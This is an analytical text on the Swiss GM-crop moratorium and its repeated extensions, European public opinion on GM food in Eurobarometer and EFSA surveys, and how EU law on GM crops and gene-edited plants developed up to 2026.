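### From missing science to missing rules

The next extension was already under way when the researchers presented their results. Markus Ritter, a farmer and member of parliament, had proposed prolonging the ban until the end of 2017, and the Federal Council supported him. *Wenig Risiken und Nutzen mit Gen-Pflanzen* (Hofmann, 2012) reported that the official reason was that Switzerland still had no law on coexistence and passing one would take years. The farmers' association took another reason from NFP 59 itself, which was that GM crops offered too little profit to justify risking the marketing advantage of a GM-free Switzerland.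 Parliament agreed to the extension.

The table shows how the main reason changed over time.

| Ban extended to | Main reasons at the time |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | NFP 59 had not finished |
| End of 2017 | No coexistence law; little benefit for farmers |
| End of 2021 | Little benefit or demand; no agreement on coexistence |
| End of 2025 | Open questions about gene editing |
| End of 2030 | Time to pass a separate law on new breeding methods |

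Opponents of the ban can reasonably complain that the conditions kept changing. In 2013 the Federal Council planned to allow GM crops from 2018, and in 2016 it proposed rules on coexistence along with a further extension of the ban. Parliament had earlier extended the ban because the country lacked such rules, but this time it accepted the extension and rejected the rules.

But the Federal Council had already mentioned two of the later reasons, coexistence and the lack of demand, in 2009, when it first asked for an extension. The missing research was the most prominent of several reasons. The others remained after NFP 59 reported, and one of them had become stronger because the programme had confirmed that the economic benefit was small.

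Parliament could reasonably give weight to that finding. Permitting GM crops would have required rules on separation, inspections and liability for contamination, but the crops would have brought farmers small gains at best. Some of the costs would have fallen on people who did not grow them. A cautious member of parliament could accept every scientific finding of NFP 59 and still vote for the ban.

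The objection to this argument is that a small profit is normally a reason for farmers not to buy a product, rather than for the state to ban it. Urs Klemm of the Konsumentenforum, a consumer organisation that favoured allowing GM crops, said the market should decide whether they were useful. The argument is also partly circular, because developers had designed most GM crops for large farms abroad and had little reason to design any for Swiss farms while farmers there could not grow them. Thomas Bernauer, a political scientist who represented the foundation's research council on the steering committee, therefore advised politicians to consider what future crops might offer, not only those already available.

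The low-benefit argument also depends on the crop. It is convincing for insect-resistant maize, which would have lost Swiss farmers money because they had few problems with the pest, but weaker for sugar beet, where the models predicted a substantial gain. A blanket ban treats both crops alike, whereas NFP 59's researchers recommended assessing each crop's economic value separately.

Repeated extensions also raised a legal problem. Rainer Schweizer, a law professor who had worked on the programme, thought that another limited extension was permissible because Switzerland had no lasting legal framework for coexistence, but that a long-term moratorium would violate the constitution. Hofmann noted in a commentary that parliament had once rejected a ten-year moratorium as too long and voters had then approved five years, yet the ban was about to reach twelve. He did not expect NFP 59 to change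 the political mood. By the end of 2030, the ban will have lasted 25 years.

### Gene editing and the law since 2021

The most recent extensions concern plants that NFP 59 hardly studied. Its field trials used older methods, which insert a gene at a random place in the plant's DNA. Newer methods can change the DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, dates from 2012, the year the NFP 59 researchers presented their results. By the time Parliament received the evidence it had waited for about the older methods, newer ones were already emerging.

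NFP 59 anticipated the later debate by recommending that regulators judge the finished plant rather than the method used to produce it. One of its examples was cisgenesis, in which scientists transfer a gene from the same or a closely related species. Researchers at ETH Zurich had given Gala apples genes from wild apples to protect them against fire blight, a bacterial disease that growers at the time treated with the antibiotic streptomycin. Scientists expected such a transfer to take about five years, compared with up to twenty by conventional breeding. Unlike the GM crops of 2012, these apples would address a problem that Swiss growers had.

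When parliament extended the ban to the end of 2025, it moved some way towards this position. Article 37a of the Gene Technology Act required the Federal Council to propose a risk-based approval procedure for plants made with new breeding techniques. The procedure would apply only to plants that contained no genes from unrelated species and had a proven added value for farmers, the environment or consumers. That last condition could make a crop's benefit, which NFP 59 had studied alongside its risks, a legal requirement for approval.

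In April 2025 the Federal Council opened a consultation on a draft Breeding Technologies Act, while the EU was preparing the regulation on new genomic techniques that it adopted in 2026. The Swiss draft would let companies apply for approval of plants made with these techniques under a separate law, with a risk assessment and a label. Crops containing genes from unrelated species would remain under the ban. Parliament then extended the ban to the end of 2030 so that it would not expire before the new law was ready.

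Opponents want to keep stricter rules for gene-edited plants as well. In February 2026 they submitted the Food Protection Initiative, which would require risk assessment, authorisation and labelling for all GM organisms, including those made with the new techniques. It is separate from the initiative on food self-sufficiency and clean drinking water on which the Swiss voted on 27 September 2026. Unless its sponsors withdraw it, the Food Protection Initiative will go to a popular vote, as the 2005 ban did.

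## What Europeans told the Eurobarometer surveys

The EU has no equivalent of the Swiss popular vote, so the best record of its citizens' views on GM crops comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion surveys. Seven surveys between 1991 and 2010 covered biotechnology. Optimism about biotechnology in general fell until 1999 and had largely recovered by 2005. Support for GM food also fell in the late 1990s, but it did not recover and was lower after the halt than during it.

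### Seven surveys, 1991–2010

The surveys took place in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010. The first two covered the then 12 member states, the next three covered 15, and the 2005 survey covered 25. According to the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), the 2010 survey reached 30,800 people in 27 member states plus Croatia, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, led the academics who designed and analysed the later surveys. The Commission paid for the surveys, but the reports carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own.

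A national sample was usually about 1,000 people, which gives a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006, *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*). In 2005 and 2010, only half the respondents answered the questions about GM food, which widens the margin to about 4.4 points. A change of three or four points in one country could therefore easily be due to chance.

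The wording also changed. Until 2005, half of the sample gave their views on "biotechnology" and the other half on "genetic engineering". In 2010 everyone was asked about both at once. The examples used to describe GM food changed too. In 1999 they were food with more protein, a longer shelf life or a different taste, all of which a shopper might want. By 2005 they were resistance to plant disease, better quality and faster growth, which partly benefit farmers. The new description could explain some of the fall in support between those years.

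### The people who didn't know

Interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer to the question about optimism, but they accepted it. About one in five people gave that answer about biotechnology in both 2005 and 2010. On GM food, 16% did not say whether it should be encouraged. Most published results leave these people out, which makes the shares of both supporters and opponents look larger than they were.

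Gaskell and his colleagues also used a stricter filter. They asked people whether a technology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and to be encouraged, and counted only those whose four answers formed one of three common patterns. This group, which they called the "decided public", made up just 49% of respondents for GM food in 2005. The table shows how much the results depend on which respondents are counted.

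| Who is counted (GM food, 2005) | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27% | 57% |
| Everyone who said whether it should be encouraged | 32% | 68% |
| The "decided public" | 42% | 58% |

Opponents are in the majority on every measure, but support ranges from about a quarter to more than two-fifths. Although 84% of participants had said whether GM food should be encouraged, CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds* reported that only around half had an opinion on it. Many of the 84% were not counted in the "decided public" because their answers to the four questions did not fit a common pattern.

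### The index of optimism

The longest-running question asked whether a technology would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse. The researchers turned the answers into an index:

index = 100 × (optimists − pessimists) ÷ (optimists + pessimists + "no effect")

The index is 100 if everyone with an opinion is optimistic, and zero if optimists and pessimists are equal in number. In 2005, 52% of respondents thought biotechnology would improve life, 12% thought it would make things worse, and 13% expected no effect. The index was therefore 100 × (52 − 12) ÷ (52 + 12 + 13), or 52.

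In 2010 the figures were 53%, 20% and 7%, which give an index of 41. The share of optimists had hardly changed, but pessimists had become more common and fewer people expected no effect. The new wording may have contributed, because "genetic engineering" had always drawn a worse response than "biotechnology". But it is unlikely to explain the whole change, since optimism about nanotechnology fell similarly over the same period.

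### Two trends that separated

The table covers the 12 countries that took part in all seven surveys, so new member states cannot affect the trend. The averages give each country's published figure equal weight. Support for GM food is the share of respondents who agreed that it should be encouraged, excluding those who answered "don't know".

| Year | Optimism index, 12 countries | Spain | United Kingdom | Support for GM food, 12 countries | Spain | United Kingdom |
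|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 54 | 82 | 53 | – | – | – |
| 1993 | 46 | 78 | 47 | – | – | – |
| 1996 | 38 | 67 | 26 | 52% | 66% | 52% |
| 1999 | 22 | 61 | 5 | 40% | 58% | 37% |
| 2002 | 35 | 71 | 17 | 42% | 61% | 46% |
| 2005 | 52 | 75 | 50 | 33% | 53% | 35% |
| 2010 | 43 | 74 | 50 | 28% | 35% | 44% |

Optimism about biotechnology and support for GM food both fell between 1996 and 1999. Optimism then recovered, and by 2005 it was almost back to its 1991 level. Support for GM food stopped falling around 2002, then fell again. Between 1999 and 2002, support rose in eight of the 15 countries then in the EU, fell in six and stayed the same in France. Over the next three years it fell in 13 of them.

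The answers probably differ because "biotechnology" covers medicine as well as food. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that people associated the word mainly with GM crops in the 1990s and with medical breakthroughs afterwards. The other answers from 2005 fit this explanation. Europeans had not turned against genetic technology in general, since half of all respondents wanted to encourage gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. Only 27% wanted to encourage GM food.

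Spain had the most experience of growing a GM crop, because its farmers planted Bt maize throughout the halt. Support for GM food there was well above average in 2005 but fell by 18 points over the next five years. Years of cultivation without an obvious disaster evidently did not guarantee public support.

British opinion took a different course. In *Climate change for biotechnology?*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003) found more optimism after 1999 and less opposition to using biotechnology in farming and food, and argued that the public was still open to persuasion. Support for GM food then fell by 11 points before rising by nine. By 2010, 44% of people in the United Kingdom supported it, still a minority but a higher share than in any of the other 31 countries.

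### What people objected to in 2010

The 2010 survey asked half of its respondents to agree or disagree with nine statements about GM food. The researchers combined the answers into four scores:

- **Benefit:** whether GM food is good for the national economy and for the respondent's family.
- **Safety:** whether it is safe for health, the environment and future generations.
- **Fairness:** whether it helps people in developing countries, or benefits some people while putting others at risk.
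- **Naturalness:** whether it is fundamentally unnatural and makes the respondent uneasy.

The average response was unfavourable on all four. Among people with an opinion, only 27% thought GM food was safe for their family's health and 30% thought it did no harm to the environment, while 76% called it unnatural. Even supporters were lukewarm about its safety and benefits.

The researchers then tested how well each score predicted support for GM food when the other three were held constant. All four mattered, but safety was by far the strongest predictor. The survey recorded the opinions together, so it cannot show which came first. Better safety evidence might have changed people's minds, but people who already disliked GM food, for whatever reason, may have called it unsafe because of that dislike.

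People did say they wanted to know about risk. The same survey described synthetic biology, the attempt to build new organisms from scratch, and asked respondents which three topics they would most want to know about before a referendum on it. Among those who chose three, 73% picked the possible risks, 61% the claimed benefits and 19% what was being done about social and ethical issues. Most respondents had never heard of synthetic biology, so these answers show what people want to know about a new technology, whereas GM food was no longer new by 2010 and 82% had heard of it.

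### Usefulness and tolerance of risk

*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) argued that people support a technology only once they see it as useful. Gaskell compared seven uses of biotechnology in the 1999 survey. People were often willing to accept some risk from a technology they thought useful, but not from one they thought had little benefit. Gaskell called those who accepted the risk "risk-tolerant supporters".

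Medicines made by GM bacteria, such as insulin for people with diabetes, offer a much larger benefit than food that keeps longer, and they had more support than GM food. Among the decided public, 47% thought these medicines risky but supported them, 40% supported them and saw no risk, and 13% were opposed. For GM food, 25% thought it risky but supported it, 22% supported it and saw no risk, and 53% were opposed.

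Later changes in opinion are consistent with Gaskell's argument. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of the decided public who supported GM food and saw no risk rose slightly, from 22% to 25%. Risk-tolerant supporters fell from 25% to 17%. Support was therefore lost among people who saw a risk and had previously considered it worth taking. (The 2005 figures include ten new member states, so the comparison is not exact.)

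In the 2005 survey, 56% of respondents said they would buy GM food if it were healthier, and 51% if it contained less pesticide residue. Approval by the relevant authorities would persuade 44%, while 48% said it would not persuade them. A lower price came last, at 36%. Official approval is the main way safety research reaches shoppers, and these answers suggest that it mattered less to them than a personal benefit.

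But Gaskell's results suggest that safety evidence could have mattered more than his argument implies. In the 1999 survey, hardly anyone opposed GM food as useless while considering it harmless. Each pattern of answers outside the three common ones attracted at most 5% of the public. Nearly all consistent opponents said GM food was risky. If research had convinced them otherwise, some might have stopped objecting, even if they still saw no reason to buy it. Or they might have objected on other grounds, since 92% of opponents also considered GM food fundamentally unnatural, which no feeding trial can test.

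### Why the surveys cannot show what the research did

Each survey questioned a new sample, so the researchers could not follow how any individual's views changed. The published questions on GM food also did not establish whether respondents had heard of a particular study. If support rises after a reassuring result, the cause may be that result or something else that happened in the meantime. In the late 1990s, other events included the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

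Optimism about biotechnology had been falling since 1991, so Pusztai's potato experiments and the monarch caterpillar study cannot have started the decline. Most of the biosafety research was unfinished at the time of the earlier surveys, so it could not have influenced them. The main SAFOTEST feeding results, for example, appeared in 2007. The last survey took place in February 2010, before the European Commission published its review of 50 research projects, which summarizes that survey.

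British support for GM food fell between 2002 and 2005, when the farm-scale evaluations found harm to weeds in GM beet and oilseed rape. The findings may have put people off, but the trend alone can't show that, because support also fell by 18 points or more in each of the Netherlands, Germany and Finland, which had not run the trials.

Comparisons between groups in the surveys offer some indirect evidence that ignorance was not the main cause of opposition to GM food. In 2005, people who had heard of GM food were no more likely to support it than people who had not, whereas people who had heard of nanotechnology or gene therapy were more favourable to those technologies. In 2010, people with a science degree or a scientist in the family were more likely than others to support GM food, but most of them still did not. If ignorance were the main cause, both comparisons should have shown larger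 differences. Both are weak tests, because having heard of GM food is not the same as knowing the results of safety research, and people who choose to study science may have been more favourable to begin with.

Distrust of scientists does not explain the opposition well either. Between 1999 and 2005, trust rose substantially, to 73% for university scientists and 64% for industry scientists, yet support for GM food fell. Six in ten respondents in the 2005 survey also wanted experts to decide about new technologies on the basis of scientific evidence. People might trust scientists in general but doubt them on this subject, or accept their findings and object for other reasons.

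### Did the halt itself cause concern?

Gaskell and colleagues raised the possibility that people may have taken the moratorium itself as a sign that there was a problem, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that a pause will calm the public. The new labelling rules, partly meant to reassure people, also seemed to have had little effect by 2005.

National bans show a similar pattern. In 2010, average support for GM food was 33% in the six member states where farmers grew GM crops and 20% in the six that had banned them. A ban may make people more suspicious, but governments may also ban what voters already dislike. Figures from 1996, before the halt and the bans, favour the second explanation, at least in part. Support was already above 60% in Spain and Portugal and only 22% in Austria. The 2010 pattern also has large exceptions, since support was 16% in Romania, where farmers grew GM crops,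 and higher in Britain, where they grew none, than anywhere else in Europe.

People could want a delay without wanting a permanent ban. In focus groups in the 1990s, Gaskell's team heard complaints about what he called "indecent haste". Participants wondered why anyone was rushing when scientists were uncertain, and why new products could not wait for the appropriate tests. This is some evidence that the public wanted research before approval, but it does not show that the same people would have accepted the products after testing.

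### What a change of words can do

Researchers can isolate the effect of information by giving it to one randomly chosen group, withholding it from another and comparing the two groups' answers. The Eurobarometer surveys included a simple experiment of this type, although it tested wording and not research findings. In 2005, half the sample was asked about "biotechnology" and the other half about "genetic engineering". The "biotechnology" half was 8 percentage points more likely to be optimistic, and the gap was more than 20 points in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Finland and Austria.

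With roughly 12,500 people in each half, a gap of 8 points is too large to be due to chance. Since nobody had learned anything new about the risks, the gap suggests that many respondents had no firm opinion, so any single percentage should be read with caution. Changing the wording could also shift national results by more than most of the changes recorded between consecutive surveys.

The 2010 survey also asked about disease-resistant apples. Interviewers said that such apples would need less pesticide, then described two ways of making them. The first was to insert a gene from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal. The second, cisgenesis, was to insert a gene from a wild apple. The table shows the answers of people who had an opinion.

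| | GM food | Apple with a gene from another species | Apple with a wild apple gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 27% | 37% | 53% |
| Not harmful to the environment | 30% | 55% | 63% |
| Unnatural | 76% | 78% | 57% |
| Should be encouraged | 27% | 33% | 55% |

The first apple is an ordinary GM food, and people considered it as unnatural as GM food in general. But they were much less worried about its effect on the environment, probably because the interviewer had mentioned pesticides. Support for it was only six points higher than for GM food in general. Using an apple gene raised support by another 22 points, which suggests that the gene's source mattered more than the environmental benefit.

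The comparison has flaws. Respondents heard about the two apples together, so the wild apple gene may have sounded good mainly in contrast to one from an animal. The safety questions also differed, since people who thought both apples were safe had to agree that the first was safe but disagree that the second was risky. Still, a difference of 22 points is large, and it appeared in some form in every country. NFP 59 recommended that regulators judge only the finished plant, but many Europeans seemed to care about the method too, and to object to genes from other species rather than to genetic engineering as such.

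### What shoppers bought

People can tell an interviewer that GM food should not be encouraged without changing what they buy. Because the EU had required GM labels since April 2004, researchers could compare what people said with what they bought. CONSUMERCHOICE, a project funded by the European Commission from 2006 to 2008, did this in several countries. Vivian Moses of King's College London coordinated it, and its members included the industry association EuropaBio and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation.

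For King's College London's *Do European Consumers Buy GM Foods?* (2008), researchers first searched shops in ten countries. They found small amounts of food with a GM label in six (Britain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain). Most of it was cooking oil from GM soybeans, or products such as margarine made with that oil. The label was typically in small print on the back. Shopkeepers reported no reaction from customers.

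The researchers then used consumer panels, whose members scan the barcodes of everything they buy. They identified households that had bought a GM-labelled product between September 2006 and October 2007, and sent questionnaires to them and to households that had not. Of the buyers, 48% said they did not buy food with a GM label, as did 51% of the non-buyers. About a quarter of the buyers said they were careful never to buy it. Overall, a third of respondents were wrong about what they had bought, and another third didn't know.

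Researchers at King's College London concluded that most shoppers do not actively avoid GM food, and that Europeans buy it "when offered the opportunity". The first claim is well supported, since people determined to avoid GM food would presumably have read the labels. The second is true but easy to overinterpret, because someone who buys cheap oil without noticing the label has not decided to accept GM food, and 58% of respondents said they did not know how to tell whether a product contained GM ingredients. The answers also came from one member of each household, who may not have bought the oil. The results show that opinions about GM food rarely influenced everyday shopping, but not that those opinions were insincere.

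Other parts of the project support the same conclusion, but less strongly. More than 1,500 staff and students at British universities who had visited North America answered a questionnaire about the food there, which carried no GM labels. Only 56% had known that much of it contained GM ingredients, and 29% of those (about 15% of all respondents) had tried to identify them, nearly always to avoid them. But university staff and students are not typical of the public, and the lack of labels made GM ingredients hard to avoid.

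"GM-free" labels had more effect. A German retailer asked customers why they had bought milk from cows raised on non-GM feed, and 20% said the label was a strong reason. These customers had made a deliberate choice, unlike most buyers of GM soybean oil. But 20% is well below the share of Germans who told Eurobarometer that they opposed GM food.

Most Europeans never had the choice of buying GM food because retailers had stopped stocking it, so low sales are poor evidence of low demand. In Britain, according to Gaskell, a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced that it would use no GM ingredients in its products, and larger chains followed to stay competitive. People in his focus groups took this as confirmation that the food had been unsafe all along. Shops' commercial decisions could therefore influence beliefs about safety without any new scientific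 evidence.

### EFSA's surveys to 2025

No later survey has continued the series in the same form. The nearest substitute is a set of food safety surveys that EFSA commissions. The *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025) followed surveys in 2010, 2019 and 2022. Its interviewers spoke to 26,374 people in the 27 member states in March and April 2025.

Eurobarometer interviewers showed people a list of possible food risks and asked which concerned them most. The five most common answers in EFSA's *Food Safety in the EU* (2025) were pesticide residues (39%), residues of antibiotics, hormones or steroids in meat (36%), additives (35%), microplastics (33%) and food poisoning (32%). GM food was not among them. Asked what mattered when they bought food, 60% mentioned cost and 46% safety, while only 14% mentioned their ethics and beliefs.

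The two series measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Europeans have stopped worrying about GM food. In the older surveys, people said whether GM food should be encouraged. In EFSA's, they chose their main worries from a list, so a person who strongly opposes GM food may still choose pesticides and microplastics. The result also depends on what else is on the list. If a new worry such as microplastics becomes prominent, fewer people may choose GM food even though nobody has changed their mind about it. European shops also sold hardly any GM-labelled food, so few people had much of it to worry about. The United Kingdom, where support had been highest in 2010, had also left the EU by then and was no longer in the sample.

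## Whether the findings changed European rules

Laws and votes are better evidence than opinion surveys of what the safety research achieved, because lawmakers usually have to give reasons. In the EU, the outcome depended on the kind of decision. After 2004 the European Commission approved dozens of GM crops for import, relying on favourable EFSA opinions but without a qualified majority of member states. It approved only one new GM crop for cultivation in the EU, and a court annulled that approval. In June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for many gene-edited plants but kept its existing rules for crops with genes from unrelated species.

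### Where the laws of 2001 and 2003 came from

Research done during the halt had little influence on the three laws that preceded its end (Directive 2001/18 and Regulations 1829/2003 and 1830/2003). The Commission published its draft of the directive in May 1998, three months before Pusztai's television interview, and the draft already included monitoring after sale and approvals that would expire. When the EU adopted the directive in March 2001, the earliest of the 11 Commission-funded environmental projects that tested for harm had been running for five months.

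| Provision | Law | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| A common method of risk assessment that covers indirect, delayed and cumulative effects | Directive 2001/18 | Disagreements among national assessors under Directive 90/220 |
| A monitoring plan for every GMO on sale | Directive 2001/18 | Uncertainty about long-term effects |
| Approvals limited to ten years | Directive 2001/18 and Regulation 1829/2003 | The same uncertainty, though no study pointed to ten years |
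| Phase-out of some antibiotic-resistance genes | Directive 2001/18 | Medical concern, and pressure from the European Parliament |
| Labels on all food and feed made from GMOs | Regulation 1829/2003 | Consumers' demand for a choice |
| No label for accidental GM content up to 0.9% | Regulation 1829/2003 | Bargaining between Parliament and the Council |
| Records of GM products at every stage of sale | Regulation 1830/2003 | The labelling rules, which depend on such records |

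Labelling was the most political of these measures. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble to Regulation 1829/2003 that consumers had asked for clear labels in numerous surveys, and that products should be labelled whether or not a laboratory could find altered DNA in them. The Commission proposed a threshold of 1% for accidental GM content, Parliament wanted 0.5%, and the final figure was 0.9%.

Labelling requires traceability. Refined oil from GM soybeans contains virtually no DNA, so only paperwork can show where it came from. The same paperwork would help a company withdraw a product that turned out to be harmful, so the traceability rule also has some safety value.

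The EU introduced monitoring and the ten-year limit because knowledge was missing, not because of any research result. Companies must look for effects that the risk assessment did not foresee, and nobody could have demonstrated such effects beforehand.

Research had a clearer influence on how regulators applied the laws. The directive required the phase-out of antibiotic-resistance genes that might harm people or the environment, but did not name them. In April 2004 EFSA's GMO panel sorted the resistance genes into three groups. It put *nptII* and *hpt*, the two genes that the ENTRANSFOOD network had cleared, in the group of least concern. Harry Kuiper, who had coordinated ENTRANSFOOD, chaired the panel. Joe Perry, the statistician from the British farm-scale evaluations, chaired it later. Publicly funded research probably had much of its influence through scientists like these, who brought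 their methods to EFSA.

In the preamble to Directive 2001/18, lawmakers asked the member states and the Commission to ensure independent research into the risks of GMOs, but they did not require approvals to wait for the results. Regulation 1829/2003 allows the Commission to consider "other legitimate factors" besides EFSA's opinion.

### Imports: approval by default

Two months after it authorised Bt11 sweet corn, the Commission approved imports of NK603 maize in the same way, and this became the routine. EFSA gave a favourable opinion, the Commission proposed approval, the member states failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, and the Commission then approved the crop on its own authority. Since 2011 an appeal committee of national representatives has replaced the Council in this procedure, but its votes have been just as inconclusive.

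By April 2015 the EU's list had 58 GMOs authorised for food or feed, including some from before the halt. The Commission added ten more on a single day that month. It acknowledged at the time that GMO decisions had come to be routinely returned to it, although this was supposed to be exceptional.

EFSA's opinions seem to have persuaded too few sceptical governments, since there was still no majority in favour as the favourable opinions accumulated. The opinions had more effect on the Commission, which has to justify any departure from them and could cite them when it overrode those governments.

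But the Commission also had an economic reason to approve imports. European farmers grow only a small part of the soy their livestock eat, and most of the soy on the world market is GM. Refusing them would have made animal feed more expensive. Safety evidence and the need for feed both favoured approval, so the import record alone cannot show which mattered more.

In 2015 the Commission proposed letting each country refuse to use imported GM food and feed. Parliament rejected this in October by 577 votes to 75, partly because national restrictions would have disrupted the EU's single market. Parliament has also passed dozens of non-binding resolutions against individual import approvals, but the Commission has not followed them. In 2017 the Commission tried to break deadlocks in the appeal committee by proposing that abstentions no longer count there, but the member states and Parliament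 never adopted the change.

### Cultivation: favourable opinions without approvals

EFSA also gave favourable opinions on crops for European fields, but the Commission mostly did not act on them. Its one approval was for Amflora, a potato that the German company BASF had developed to produce industrial starch. Amflora contained *nptII*, and EFSA reconsidered that gene before the Commission approved the potato in March 2010. BASF stopped selling it in Europe in 2012. In December 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval on procedural rather than safety grounds, because the Commission had not sent its revised proposals back to the member states.

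The insect-resistant maize 1507 is an even clearer example of the pattern. Its developers applied in 2001, and EFSA repeatedly gave it favourable opinions, with advice on how to protect sensitive butterflies from the pollen. In September 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. When ministers voted in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize and five supported it, but the opponents had only 210 of the 260 weighted votes needed to reject it. Under the rules for this application, the Commission then had to approve the maize, but it did not.

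In 2017 the member states failed to reach a majority on whether to approve two maizes, 1507 and Bt11, for cultivation and whether to renew the approval of a third, MON 810. The Commission left all three undecided. MON 810 therefore stayed legal while its renewal was pending, and it remains the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially.

Few farmers plant Bt maize even where governments allow it. Czech farmers began growing it on small areas in 2005, but the area has since fallen to zero because of the administrative burden, according to iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou*.

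The difference between imports and cultivation suggests that EFSA's opinions were not enough to get a crop approved. Growing a crop raises environmental questions, such as gene flow and harm to insects, that mostly don't arise from importing its grain, so some extra caution is reasonable. But EFSA had considered those questions and proposed ways of limiting the risks. The economic need for cultivation was less pressing than the demand for imported feed.

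### The bans on MON 810

Several governments went further and banned MON 810 on their own territory, starting with Austria in 1999. Hungary followed in 2005, France in 2008, and Luxembourg and Germany in 2009. Directive 2001/18 allows a safeguard ban only if new information, or a reassessment of existing information, gives detailed grounds for considering the crop a risk. In 2008 EFSA examined the cases Austria, France, Greece and Hungary had made against the maize and found no new evidence in any of them that would justify a ban.

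Germany's agriculture minister relied partly on two recent laboratory studies, one on ladybird larvae and one on water fleas. Like the first monarch experiment, these studies suggested the toxin might be harmful but did not measure how much of it the animals would encounter in or near a field. Germany's advisory commission on biological safety disagreed and saw no danger to the environment.

The bans survived anyway, because the Commission could not lift them if a qualified majority of member states objected. In June 2005 ministers reached that majority against all eight of its proposals to lift national bans, and in March 2009 they rejected its proposals on Austria and Hungary. Each time, 22 governments voted to keep the bans. Governments agreed that no country should have to grow a GM crop, even though they could not agree on whether to reject individual crops.

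Courts were stricter about evidence. In 2011 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a government taking emergency action must show urgency and a situation that could involve a clear and serious risk. The French Council of State then annulled France's ban, and in 2013 it annulled a replacement. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Italian farmers prosecuted for planting MON 810, that the precautionary principle did not allow Italy to ban the maize without evidence of a likely serious risk.

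### The WTO ruling

The WTO panel reported in September 2006, more than two years after approvals resumed. It found that a general halt had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, and that this had caused "undue delay". It also found such delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether the EU was entitled to require approval before sale.

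The EU argued that scientific uncertainty justified waiting. The panel replied that a regulator in doubt can instead approve a product for a limited time, attach conditions, or refuse the product and review the refusal later. Under this reasoning, a government may act cautiously on incomplete evidence, but it may not put off the decision indefinitely.

The panel also ruled against nine national bans, including one that Italy had imposed under the novel foods regulation. The scientific record was decisive here, because trade law allows provisional bans only when there is too little evidence for a risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops, so there was evidently enough evidence, and the governments had produced no assessment of their own that supported a ban.

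The practical effect was mostly on trade. After the ruling, the Commission narrowed its demands on Austria to allowing imports of MON 810 and the herbicide-tolerant maize T25 as food and feed. The Council again failed to decide, and in May 2008 the Commission ordered Austria to lift that part of its bans, while the ban on cultivation remained.

### The opt-out of 2015

Directive 2015/412 allowed governments to refuse cultivation without claiming that a crop was dangerous. They may now cite land use, agricultural policy, socio-economic effects or the wish to keep GM material out of other crops, as long as their reasons do not conflict with EFSA's environmental assessment.

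For crops that were already approved or awaiting approval, a government could ask the company to exclude its territory without giving a reason. The exclusion took effect if the company did not object within 30 days. By October 2015, 17 member states had done this for their whole territory, Belgium for Wallonia, and Britain for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies did not object.

The research contributed to this change, though perhaps not in the way its sponsors wanted. It had helped make the safety arguments for national bans hard to defend before EFSA and the courts, so governments obtained a law that did not require those arguments, and they continued to keep the crops out. Opponents of GM crops could fairly reply that the old law had forced governments to present every objection as a safety problem, and that the new one let them give their real reasons.

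### The compulsory rat study of 2013

In one case the EU made its rules stricter than its scientific advisers had recommended. EFSA considered a 90-day rat study of a whole GM food useful only if earlier tests, such as the comparison of composition, had raised a particular question. But in April 2013 the Commission made the study compulsory for each new GM crop with a single inserted trait or set of traits, under Implementing Regulation 503/2013. It adopted the rule less than seven months after Séralini's paper appeared, and after EFSA had rejected the paper's conclusions. The timing suggests that the Commission also wanted to reassure the public, though it had been preparing new data requirements before the paper appeared.

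The rule came with a promise, unusual in this history, that the Commission would review the requirement in the light of research and publish the results by 30 June 2016. One purpose of the GRACE feeding trials was to inform that review. The GRACE researchers concluded that routine 90-day studies without a specific question added little to the assessment, but the requirement stayed in force.

There is a case for keeping the requirement for animal feeding trials, because many people find it hard to accept that a new food can go on sale before any animal has eaten it in a trial, and because comparing the food's composition with that of its conventional counterpart can miss unexpected changes. But a trial of the usual size can reliably detect only a large effect. The Commission had given a date for reviewing the requirement but had not said which result would end it.

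### The regulation on new genomic techniques

The 2026 reform began with a court case. Directive 2001/18 exempts older mutagenesis techniques, which use radiation or chemicals, from approval because of their long safety record. In July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer mutagenesis techniques. A plant with one deliberately altered letter of DNA therefore needed the same approval as Bt maize, while a plant with thousands of random mutations needed none. According to the European Commission, the member states asked for a study of the problem, which the Commission published in April 2021, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023.

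The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two techniques. In targeted mutagenesis, scientists change DNA at chosen places. In cisgenesis, they insert DNA that breeders could also have introduced by crossing. The resulting plants fall into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
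| Genetic changes | Small or few enough to arise naturally or through conventional breeding | All other changes made with the same techniques |
| Herbicide tolerance or production of a known insecticide | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Risk assessment as a GMO | None | Case by case |
| Labels | On seed only | On seed, food and feed |
| National bans on cultivation under the GMO opt-out | Not available | Available |
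| Organic farming | Banned | Banned |

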